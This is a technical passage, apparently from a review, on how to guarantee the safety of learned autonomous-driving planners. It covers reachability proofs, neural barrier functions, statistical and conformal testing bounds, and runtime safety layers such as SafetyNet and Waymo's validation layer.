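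The same study shows that proof can be worth the effort because it can reveal dangers that random simulation rarely encounters. In another drone scenario, a million random simulations produced only seven collisions, but reachability analysis revealed the danger immediately because the computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle. The overlap alone would not have proved that a collision was possible, because the computed set is larger than the true one.

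Applying this to a car is harder, because the obstacles stood still and their positions were known. Computing the reachable sets took one to two minutes for simple robots and 36 minutes for a drone with 12 state variables, whereas a car replans several times a second. The sets can be computed in advance, and checking a stored collection against new obstacle positions took 0.12 seconds. A planner with a fixed library of trajectories could use such sets, but it would need them for every relevant speed and road surface, and would still have to predict how other road users move. The certificate also covers only how well the robot follows a path, not whether the planner ranks paths correctly. The system is safe only because the robot never drives an uncertified path. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) similarly certifies a backup controller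 for robot arms and leaves the learned motion unverified.

### Learned safety functions

Some researchers train a network whose output is meant to be a proof of safety in itself. They use a barrier function, a formula *B* that gives each state of the vehicle a number. If *B* meets two conditions, a vehicle that starts with *B* at zero or above can stay there forever. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state them in a form that a program can check:

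1. *B* is negative in every unsafe state.
2. Wherever *B* is zero or more, some control within the vehicle's limits keeps the rate of change of *B* at or above −*αB*, where *α* is a positive constant.

The second condition lets *B* fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero. For a car approaching a wall at speed *v*, with maximum braking of 4 m/s², a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance:

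*B* = distance − *v*² / (2 × 4)

At 20 m/s the braking distance is 50 metres. If the car brakes at a rate *b*, *B* changes by −20 + 5*b* metres per second. With *α* = 0.5 per second, the second condition requires:

| Distance to the wall | *B* | Fastest permitted fall in *B* | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | None |
| 60 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 3 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 4 m/s² |

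A component that enforces the condition would leave the planner free at 90 metres and demand full braking at 50.

*B* is harder to write down for real vehicles and irregular obstacles. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives it from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For each state, this method computes how close the vehicle will come to any obstacle if it does its best to stay clear. In the wall example, this value is exactly *B* for a car moving towards the wall. In general, a program has to compute the value on a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. Each new arrangement of obstacles also needs a new computation, which takes seconds to minutes. Derajić therefore trains networks on solutions computed in advance, so that a robot can get an estimate within its control cycle.

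The guarantee does not extend to the network's estimate. Suppose a network is accurate to within 2 metres. At 20 m/s and 49 metres from the wall, the true value is −1, but the network may output +1 and so classify the state as safe. Even with full braking from that moment, the car hits the wall at about 10 km/h. An error in the slope of the estimate can do more harm. At 50 metres, the network may output the correct value, zero, but overestimate by a factor of two how much braking improves it. Braking at 2 m/s² would then appear sufficient, when the car needs 4 m/s².

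Derajić reduces the first problem by having the network learn only a non-negative amount to subtract from the measured distance. The estimate can then never exceed the actual distance, so the network cannot class a position inside a detected obstacle as safe, however badly it is trained. The network can still underestimate the braking distance, as in the example. When a new obstacle comes into view, the function changes at once, and the robot may already be outside the new safe set.

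Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, and violations between samples can greatly reduce safety. When Nath and colleagues tested a neural barrier function from earlier work as a baseline for their own method, only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

Researchers may also be tempted to give up proof for speed in reachability analysis. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a vehicle's reachable set. It took 0.1 seconds per step, while the conventional program took 10 seconds. The two methods gave the same verdict in all 200 simulated scenarios, which involved one or two vehicles. But in the single-vehicle scenarios, the network's sets covered on average only 98.6% of the reference area after one step and 95.1% after five. If a set was 10 metres long and the missing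 5% lay at one end, the vehicle could be half a metre beyond the predicted limit. Because its sets may be too small, the network gives a good estimate of where the vehicle could go, but not a proof.

One remedy is to correct the learned function statistically, which gives a guarantee with a stated probability. The other is to verify it after training, as Vertovec and colleagues do. This is harder than bounding a network's output because the second condition also involves the network's slopes. A network's slope is a product of its layers' slopes, each known only within a range. Vertovec and colleagues enclose every such product between linear bounds, combine these with bounds on the vehicle's motion, and split the state space further wherever the result is too loose. This lets them verify larger networks than earlier methods based on logic solvers, and networks with smooth activation functions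 as well as ReLUs.

The number of state variables still limits verification. Dividing each variable's range into 20 intervals gives 400 cells for two variables and 64 million for six. A verifier that splits cells only where necessary needs far fewer, but the number still grows steeply, and a traffic scene with ten other road users took 63 variables to describe.

### What blocks a proof for a full cost network

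*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field faces a basic conflict, because the complexity that makes learned robot controllers capable also makes them hard to analyse. The size of a planner's cost network is only part of what makes it hard to verify.

Engineers would first have to describe every sensor input that the car could realistically receive. They can't do this by letting each pixel vary independently, because a range wide enough to turn day into night also includes countless images that no camera could produce, and the network may fail on those. Ghalan and colleagues avoided this by varying a single parameter between two rendered images, but a road scene has many parameters, including the sun's angle, the weather, and the position and appearance of every road user. Dividing the ranges of ten parameters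 into 16 intervals each would produce about 10¹² combinations.

An image generator can reduce the number of inputs that the verifier has to cover. One problem set in the 2025 competition joins two networks. The first generates a picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, including the vehicle's distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then has to cover only those five inputs, even though the networks have up to 68 million parameters. The proof holds for pictures that the generator can produce, but it cannot show whether these include everything a real camera might capture.

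A cost network that takes a list of detected objects as input would be easier to verify than one that takes images, because positions and speeds have natural limits. The proof would then depend on an assumed limit on perception errors.

Comparing candidates adds further work, because showing that one safe trajectory has a lower cost than 200 unsafe ones means proving that 200 cost gaps are positive. The verifier has to bound each gap directly, since separate bounds on the two costs can overlap even when their order never changes. In the toy network, the unsafe candidate costs between 2.5 and 6.5 and the safe one between 1 and 5, but the gap is always 1.5. Hydra-MDP's library has up to 8,192 trajectories, and a different safe one may have the lowest cost in each small region of scenes.

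The set of safe trajectories also changes from scene to scene. If a pedestrian may be anywhere within a two-metre stretch, some candidate trajectories are safe for some of the pedestrian's possible positions and unsafe for others. The verifier therefore needs the true scene as well as the image, and has to split the input wherever a candidate changes from safe to unsafe. If another network generates the candidates, they change with the image too, and the proof has to cover both networks together.

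Finally, the planner makes a new decision several times a second. A verifier can follow the car through many planning cycles, as Nath and colleagues did with their robots, but its bounds widen at every step. The alternative is to prove the ordering and recursive feasibility for a single cycle in all scenes within the operational design domain, then extend the result to a whole journey by induction. This avoids the widening bounds, but engineers can no longer restrict the proof to scenes that the car can reach from a known start, so the description of realistic inputs must cover the whole domain.

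## What can statistical methods guarantee?

Statistical methods avoid many of the obstacles to a proof, because engineers can apply them without analysing the network's weights or describing every possible image. Engineers test the planner on a sample of situations and calculate an upper limit on how often it could fail in others from the same source. This limit is never zero, and it does not apply to situations from a different source.

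### Tests without a failure

Suppose a planner fails in a fraction *p* of all scenarios. If the test scenarios are random and independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A planner with a failure rate of 2% would pass 300 scenarios only 0.2% of the time, so a clean result makes such a rate implausible. The usual limit is the failure rate at which a clean result has a 5% chance:

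upper limit on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a planner completes 300 test scenarios without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.99%. With no failures in *n* tests, this upper limit is close to 3/*n*, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many tests. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The formula assumes random scenarios. Three hundred variations of one junction provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated scenes, and scenarios that engineers picked by hand are not a random sample of traffic. A team that fixes a failure and then passes the same 300 scenarios can't use the formula either, because it has adapted the software to those scenarios.

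### Deaths per mile

For the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to road deaths in 2016, with each mile as one test. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need fewer miles, while more demanding questions need many more:

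| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

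The mileage in the last row gives cars that are truly 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, they would have only an even chance.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same total distance. Ghalan and colleagues cite a similar estimate for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where demonstrating an improvement would take 6.62 billion test kilometres.

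### After a software update

Each mile tests only the software that drove it. If an update changes the planner, its failure rate may change too, and miles driven before the update no longer bound it. Suppose the fleet of 100 cars receives new software every month. It drives 1.8 million miles between updates, and a month without deaths shows only that the death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

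Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can argue that an update did not affect a particular behaviour. This argument is not statistical, and it is hard to make for a neural network because retraining can change every output. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying changes in performance would take many millions of miles as the cars improved. In simulation, a team can repeat all its tests after every change, which takes computing time instead of years of driving.

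### Importance sampling for rare collisions

Simulation also lets engineers create dangerous situations more often than they occur. Importance sampling does this deliberately and then corrects for it. Each simulated run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in real traffic / probability of the situation in the test

estimated collision rate = the sum of the weights of the runs that end in a collision / the number of runs

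Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 1,000, and the car hits it in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The true collision rate is 0.0001. The table compares 1,000 ordinary runs with 1,000 runs in which half are ordinary and half begin with hard braking:

| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with hard braking | 1 | About 500 |
| Expected collisions | 0.1 | 50 |
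| Weight of each collision | 1 | 0.002 |
| Expected estimate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Both methods are right on average, but the ordinary runs will most likely contain no collisions. Ordinary sampling would need about 530,000 runs to match the precision of the 1,000 weighted ones. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives an example in which estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 1% takes 10 million ordinary samples.

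The gain is smaller when nobody knows in advance what causes collisions. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system on a simulated highway and needed 2 to 20 times less effort than ordinary sampling. Another technique, splitting, copies the simulation runs that come closest to a collision and continues from there. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), ordinary simulation of lane-changing vehicles gave an estimated collision probability of zero, while a splitting method gave an estimate of about one in 10 million.

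An importance-sampling estimate can miss any type of collision that the test rarely produces. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, therefore draw a fixed share of the runs from ordinary traffic, as in the example. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. They also prove an upper limit on the true rate:

limit = estimate + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*) / *N*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*) / (3(*N* − 1))

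Here *N* is the number of runs, *V* the variance of the weighted results, *W* the largest possible weight and 1 − *β* the confidence. In the example, at 95% confidence, the three terms are 0.0001, 0.00004 and 0.017. The estimate is 0.01%, but the guaranteed limit is 1.7%, higher than the 0.3% that 1,000 collision-free ordinary runs would give. The limit is high because a single unexpected collision in an ordinary run would have a weight of 2 and add 0.002 to the estimate, twenty times its current value. The method did better in the researchers' own test, in which one car followed another under cruise control and just under 1% of starting states led to a collision. As the number of runs grew, the weighted limit approached the true rate faster than the standard limit did.

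All these figures also depend on the assumed traffic model. If drivers really brake hard in one encounter out of 200, the true collision rate in the example is 0.0005, five times the estimate, and further simulation with the same model will not reveal the error. Engineers who learn the right frequency can recompute the weights without repeating the runs. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that models fitted to recorded traffic match normal driving but drastically underestimate rare, dangerous behaviour. It describes an earlier simulator that reached plausible collision rates only after a correction of several orders of magnitude.

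### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin. Engineers collect calibration scenes that played no part in training the prediction network. In each scene they record the largest distance, at any moment of the planning horizon, between where the network predicted a road user would be and where that person or vehicle actually was. With 99 scenes and a target of 95%, the margin is the *k*-th smallest of these errors, where:

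*k* = (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95

If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the planner keeps 1.8 metres more than its normal clearance from every predicted position.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. The 99 scenes and one new scene give 100 errors. If the new scene comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the margin is then larger. With 99 scenes, the target cannot exceed 99%, and a target of 99.9% needs at least 999 scenes.

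Engineers can make the guarantee cover the whole plan by recording the largest error over the horizon, as *JEPA-Shield* (2026) also does. If they calibrated each moment separately at 95%, the road user could leave the margin at some point in far more than 5% of plans. When a scene has several road users, engineers have to record the largest error among all of them.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration scenes as well as over new scenes. A particular set of 99 may be unusually easy, and about 5% of sets produce a margin that covers fewer than 91% of new scenes. Coverage can also vary between types of scene. If it is 98.9% in the nine-tenths of scenes with good visibility and only 60% in the rest, the average is still 95%.

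A conformal margin also differs from the reachable sets of earlier sections, which contain everything a road user could do under the stated assumptions. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains the next sample with a stated probability but need not be close to the full reachable set. For example, it can leave out a rare emergency manoeuvre.

### Calibrating the plan that the car selects

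A margin around predicted motion does not account for the planner's tendency to select trajectories whose danger it has underestimated. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, therefore calibrate the selected trajectory directly. They compare its predicted clearance, the smallest gap to any other road user over four seconds, with the gap to where the others actually went. The conformal correction is a high quantile of predicted minus actual clearance, and they certify a plan if its predicted clearance is at least as large as the correction.

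They tested this on 300 recorded drives from nuPlan, a driving data set, with one plan per drive. Half the drives served for calibration and half for testing. An existing planner, PDM-Closed, supplied 15 candidates per plan. Chang and Ahmed estimated clearance either from a single predicted future or from the average over the worst 10% of sampled futures:

| Clearance estimate | Correction, 90% target | Plans certified | Correction, 95% target | Plans certified |
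|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 3.66 m | 40.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 0.24 m | 84.0% |

The same correction applies to every plan, so a few very optimistic estimates make all plans harder to certify. Estimates based on the worst futures were rarely too optimistic and needed almost no correction. At the 90% target, the true clearance was at least as large as the certified value in 93.3% of test drives when the estimates used a single future and 96.7% when they used the worst futures.

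A certified plan overlapped another road user in 1 of the 150 test drives with the single future and in 3 with the worst futures. These rates, 0.7% and 2%, are well below the 10% of drives that the guarantee allows.

The guarantee holds only if the whole procedure, from generating candidates to selecting one, stays fixed after calibration, so a software update requires a new calibration here too. It covers the mixture of cities in the sample rather than each city. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the single-future correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore, although these figures are unstable with 50 drives per city.

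The other road users in the recordings could not react to the selected plan. Chang and Ahmed also ran 50 closed-loop simulations with a simpler, uncalibrated version of their rule, and clearances barely changed. They claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving.

### When the planner changes how others behave

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration scenes and the new scene would be equally likely in any order. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. A new city, season or planner can break it. For example, pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so scenes recorded with a cautious planner may not represent those a bolder planner will encounter.

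Recalibrating alone does not solve the problem. If the new scenes give a smaller margin, the planner drives closer to people, they react differently, and the margin is out of date again. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated this with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They deliberately used a prediction model that left out the pedestrian's reaction. A margin calibrated without interaction was about 0.54 in the simulation's units of distance, and the pedestrian's path almost never stayed within it, although the target was 90%.

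Their own method starts with a very large margin and reduces it in rounds. In each round the car drives with the current plan, and the researchers calibrate on the results. They then add an allowance for how much the next change of plan could alter the pedestrian's path:

new margin ≥ calibrated margin + sensitivity × change in the plan

The margin settled at about 0.78 and met the 90% target throughout. In a second simulation, with drones, the margin started at 8 metres and fell to 3.8 metres after one round and to about 1 metre after five. The method needs a limit on how strongly others react to a change in the plan, which is hard to establish for real pedestrians. It also needs many runs with each plan, 1,000 per round in the car simulation.

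*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that real deployments rarely preserve exchangeability. Its method tests for exchangeability while the robot is moving and, if the test fails, switches to a margin that adapts to recent errors. The guarantee then covers the average miss rate over time, which allows a run of misses in one difficult encounter if enough easy driving surrounds it.

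### From one plan to an hour of driving

Even a valid guarantee for each plan can be weak over a journey. A car that makes 10 plans a second makes 36,000 an hour. With 99.9% coverage, the expected number of misses is:

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 per hour

Most misses would not cause a collision, because the road user may move away from the car or the car may replan in time. Misses also tend to cluster, because consecutive plans share the same scene, so the 36 might all belong to a few encounters. But if one miss in 10,000 led to a collision, the car would have a collision about every 280 hours. Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers correspond to one reported crash every 21,000 hours at 25 mph.

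Engineers can instead calibrate on whole drives, using the largest error in each drive. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for errors in a vehicle's estimate of its own state, and requires the calibration runs to come from the same closed-loop process as the later driving. If each drive lasts an hour, 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 recorded hours, and the margin must cover the largest error among an hour's 36,000 plans in nearly every hour. To allow one uncovered hour in a million, engineers would need 999,999 hours, or about 25 million miles at 25 mph, all driven with the same software.

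### Correcting a learned safety function

Sampling can also repair the learned safety functions from the previous section. In the wall example, a network classed a state as safe by giving it the value +1, although the car could no longer stop in time. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would exclude that state.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, turned this into a procedure:

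1. Draw *N* random states with values above the current threshold.
2. Simulate the vehicle from each state, using the controller that the learned function implies.
3. If any run ends in a collision, raise the threshold to the highest value among the states that failed, and start again with new states.
4. Stop when all *N* runs are safe.

This is a form of scenario optimisation, which chooses a value that works in every sampled case and then bounds how often it fails in new ones. If the procedure stops, then with confidence 1 − *β* at most a fraction *ε* of the states above the threshold are unsafe, provided that:

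*N* ≥ (2/*ε*) × (ln(1/*β*) + 1)

For *ε* = 0.001 and *β* = 10⁻¹⁶, this condition requires 75,683 samples. The zero-failure formula requires about 36,800, so the condition is sufficient but not the tightest possible. Very high confidence requires relatively few extra samples because *N* grows only with the logarithm of 1/*β*, whereas halving *ε* doubles *N*. Lin and Bansal tried the procedure on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, using a deliberately undertrained network. The procedure stopped after four rounds with a threshold of 0.37.

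A single bad state with a high value can force the threshold up and exclude many safe states. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If *k* of the *N* samples fail, the bound is the value of *ε* at which:

the sum, for *i* from 0 to *k*, of C(*N*, *i*) × *ε*ⁱ × (1 − *ε*)^(*N* − *i*) = *β*

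C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* samples out of *N*. With *k* = 0, the formula becomes the zero-failure bound. Lin and Bansal also prove that conformal prediction leads to the same formula.

In a simulation of three vehicles avoiding each other, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states failed, and the method guaranteed that at least 99.974% of the states above the threshold were safe. Allowing no failures would have raised the guarantee to 99.999%, but the certified region would have shrunk from 81% to 56% of the state space.

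These percentages are shares of states, not of driving time. The samples came from the whole region above the threshold, while a real car may spend much of its time in a small part of it. If the unsafe 0.026% of states lie near the threshold, where a safety controller would take over, the car could be in them far more than 0.026% of the time. Engineers can sample states in proportion to how often the car visits them, but this requires a traffic model, and the guarantee then depends on that model being right.

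## Can an independent check make up for an unverified cost?

A statistical limit applies only to the software that passed the tests, so it no longer holds after the planner is updated. Engineers can avoid this problem with a runtime check, a separate component that examines each chosen trajectory while the car is driving and replaces it if it might be unsafe. They then have to verify the check instead of the planner.

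### Why the cost might stop mattering for safety

If the check never accepts an unsafe trajectory and always has a safe one to replace it, the car drives only safe trajectories, whatever costs the network produces. For example, if the network gives a collision a cost of 1 and firm braking a cost of 99, the check rejects the collision and the car brakes. Bad costs still make the ride slower and less comfortable.

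Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a version of this argument. Their safety layer accepts the planner's action if it passes the check. Otherwise it tells the planner which limits the action broke and asks for another. If the second action also fails, the safety layer substitutes its own. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. Every action that the check accepts is safe. (The check may also reject some safe ones.)
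2. The car starts in a state where the safety layer has a safe action, and that action always leads to another such state.
3. The safety layer is working within the conditions for which its designers showed that the first two assumptions hold.

The proof takes only a few lines, because the car can only receive actions that passed the check or came from the safety layer. Showing that its assumptions hold on a real road is the hard part.

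Pek and colleagues conclude that only the safety layer needs certification, and that engineers can change the planner at any time. Prototypes of their layer have a few thousand lines of code, short enough to check with tools that prove programs correct. Abouelazm and colleagues' planner, by comparison, has 86 million learned parameters. According to Hu and colleagues, deployed vehicles already often use a learned planner to choose the manoeuvre and conventional methods as a safeguard.

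### One planning cycle

Pek and Althoff place their safety layer between the planner and the controller. The planner can assume that other road users will do whatever is most likely, but the safety layer allows for everything they could lawfully do. In each cycle, the layer:

1. computes the area that each road user could occupy over the next few seconds;
2. finds the last moment in the planned trajectory at which the car could still escape by braking or swerving;
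3. plans that escape, called the fail-safe trajectory, and attaches it to the part of the plan before that moment;
4. lets the car drive the combined trajectory if it stays clear of all the occupied areas, and stores it;
5. otherwise keeps the car on the combined trajectory from the previous cycle.

In one road test, the car was travelling at 12.6 m/s when a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard. The safety layer let the original plan continue for 3.25 seconds, then steered the car onto the hard shoulder. Intervening this late gives the danger time to pass, but it can make the evasive manoeuvre sharp. In another test, the car swerved around a dummy pedestrian with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², about half that of gravity.

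The stored trajectory also protects against computer faults. Pek and colleagues propose keeping it in a duplicate memory, so that the car can finish the manoeuvre even if the safety layer's own computer fails.

### How often the check intervenes

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the safety layer stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. The BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments, although the traffic situations were simple.

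Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the approach on critical city scenes recorded in real traffic (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020). The vehicle drove only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users. Here "safe" means that the car does not cause an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules.

A check that can handle a terrible planner might still interrupt a good one too often. To measure this, Pek and Althoff applied theirs to recordings of a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich in commuter traffic. In the worst of four drives, it rejected 101 of 6,157 plans, or 1.64%. They examined each rejection by hand:

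| Reason for the rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Measurements of the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The program that computes escapes failed to find one | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

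More than half of the rejections were needless, but engineers can fix the causes of most of them. For example, the software had no right-of-way rules, so it assumed that oncoming cars might turn across the car's path. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

A person was driving, so the rate of 1.64% is weak evidence of how often the check would reject a learned planner. The researchers also applied the check after the drives, so the recordings cannot show how traffic would have reacted to the interventions.

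### SafetyNet, and why some collisions remained

SafetyNet, which Vitelli and colleagues presented in 2021, uses a simpler check, a rule-based layer that tests whether the learned plan is physically drivable, obeys traffic rules and keeps clear of the predicted positions of other road users. If the plan fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane while keeping a steady speed, keeping their distance or stopping. It runs the same tests on these alternatives, and the car follows the one that passes and is closest to the learned plan.

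The researchers compared the planner, trained on 300 hours of human driving, with and without this layer in closed-loop simulation:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%, and the ride became smoother, though the car was more often too hesitant. But the planner alone was very poor, with a collision about every 11 miles, and the complete system still had one about every 217 miles. (The researchers counted any gap under 5 centimetres as a collision.)

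Vitelli and colleagues give two main reasons for the remaining failures. The layer did not limit how close the car could get to the edge of its lane, and it did not fully allow for errors in predicting how other road users would move. In one simulated failure, the learned planner had moved the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, and this plan passed the check. Then an oncoming vehicle abruptly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

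SafetyNet looks for a fallback only after rejecting a plan, and by then none may exist. It therefore does not guarantee the proof's second assumption, that a safe action always exists. Pek and Althoff's layer would have let the car approach the line only if the plan already included a verified escape.

The true collision rate could be higher than in the simulation, because the researchers built the scenes from recorded perception output. A pedestrian whom perception missed would not appear in the simulation, so the car could not hit them. SafetyNet also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the rule-based layer was in control 7.9% of the time. That distance is too short to measure the collision rate, because at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, the expected number in 150 miles is only 0.7.

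### Ways to intervene

Both systems replace a finished trajectory. A check can also act earlier, while the planner is still choosing:

| Method | What it changes | What happens if every proposal is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reject and replace | The final trajectory | The car drives the substitute |
| Filter | The list of candidates | No candidate is left, so the car needs a substitute |
| Re-rank | The order of the candidates | The car drives an unsafe candidate |
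| Raise costs | The costs, before the planner makes its final candidates | The car drives something unsafe, unless raising the costs leads to a new candidate that is safe |

Filtering is less disruptive than replacing the final trajectory, because the planner can still use the cost to choose the most comfortable of the candidates that pass. Pek and colleagues' framework filters candidates this way when the planner offers several trajectories. Re-ranking is the weakest method, since it can only choose among the proposals it receives.

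**Raising the cost.** Abouelazm and colleagues call their version of the fourth method cost repair. It replaces the learned cost with (1 − *E*) × learned cost + *E* × 100, the correction described earlier, where *E* is an outside penalty between 0 and 1. In their red-light demonstration, re-ranking could not help the comparison planner, SparseDrive, because all its candidates entered the forbidden area. Cost repair acts before their planner blends similar samples into final candidates, and it moved some of the blends towards samples that obeyed the light. The variety of samples matters here, and on the German recordings their planner's candidates ended an average of 11.9 metres apart, compared with 3.4 metres for SparseDrive's.

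The repair does not guarantee a safe trajectory, because flagged samples keep some weight in the blend. Within each group of 32 similar samples, the weights are:

weight = exp(−cost / *λ*) / the sum of exp(−cost / *λ*) over the group

The constant *λ* controls how strongly the planner favours low costs, and by default "cost" means the average over the whole trajectory. Suppose that *λ* is 10, every sample has a learned cost of 10 at each of six time steps, and 24 of the 32 samples enter the forbidden area:

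| When *E* = 1 for the 24 samples | Their average cost | Their combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| At all six time steps | 100 | 0.04% |
| At the last time step only | 25 | 40% |

In the second case, the forbidden samples still supply 40% of the blend, because five harmless time steps dilute the penalty. The planner can also weight each time step separately, but this does not solve the problem, because the acceleration that carries the car into the junction comes before the penalized time step. If all 32 samples have a cost of 100 throughout, they receive equal weights, so the blend is an average of forbidden trajectories.

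The planner then executes the blended trajectory without scoring it again. Engineers could add a check that rejects this trajectory if it breaks the rule. Repairing the cost would then improve the planner's proposals, while safety would depend on the check and on the trajectory that replaces a rejected one.

**Editing the trajectory.** *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a system that estimates how able the original planner still is to handle the situation. If the estimates are too low, a second component shifts the planned trajectory slightly forwards, backwards or sideways. In a recorded hazardous scene it had not been trained on, the system intervened three times and then left the original planner in control for the rest of the drive. Such edits interfere less than an emergency stop, but their safety depends on the estimates being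 right.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also uses an onboard check. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a separate validation layer that verifies the trajectories the car's generative model produces. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that the layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It describes the layer as a "hard backstop" but also as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning.

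A check can be both, but what engineers then have to verify depends on what the learned part does:

| Role of the learned part | What needs verifying |
|---|---|
| It supplies detected objects and predictions to fixed rules | The rules, and limits on the errors in their inputs |
| It can reject trajectories that the fixed rules accept, but not the reverse | The fixed rules with their inputs, and the substitute trajectory |
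| It decides alone whether a trajectory is acceptable | The network itself |
| It can overrule a fixed rule, for example to cross a solid line around a broken-down car | Every exception that it could grant |

A network that can only reject is the easiest to justify, because its mistakes cause extra interventions, which are harmless if the substitute is safe. A network that decides alone is hard to verify for most of the same reasons as a cost network. Engineers would no longer have to compare hundreds of costs, but they would still have to describe every realistic sensor input. Neither post explains which role the learned part plays, how often the layer makes mistakes or what the car does after a rejection.

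The layer's independence is also unclear. The 2025 post describes a single model component that predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, one error could both produce a dangerous trajectory and prevent the layer from detecting it. However, the model also outputs objects and road features in an explicit form, and fixed rules could use these to check a trajectory without relying on the validation signals.

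Waymo argues that such a layer is essential. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that the industry standards Waymo wants also favour Waymo, and it gives no test results for the comparison.

### When the check makes the same mistake as the planner

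A check that uses the planner's own list of objects will accept a path through a pedestrian whom perception has missed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the system had failed to detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

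*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues) cites a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, events where a test vehicle's automated driving was switched off. Perception errors directly caused 21% of them and may have contributed to another 53%. A check that covers only planning therefore leaves out a major source of disengagements.

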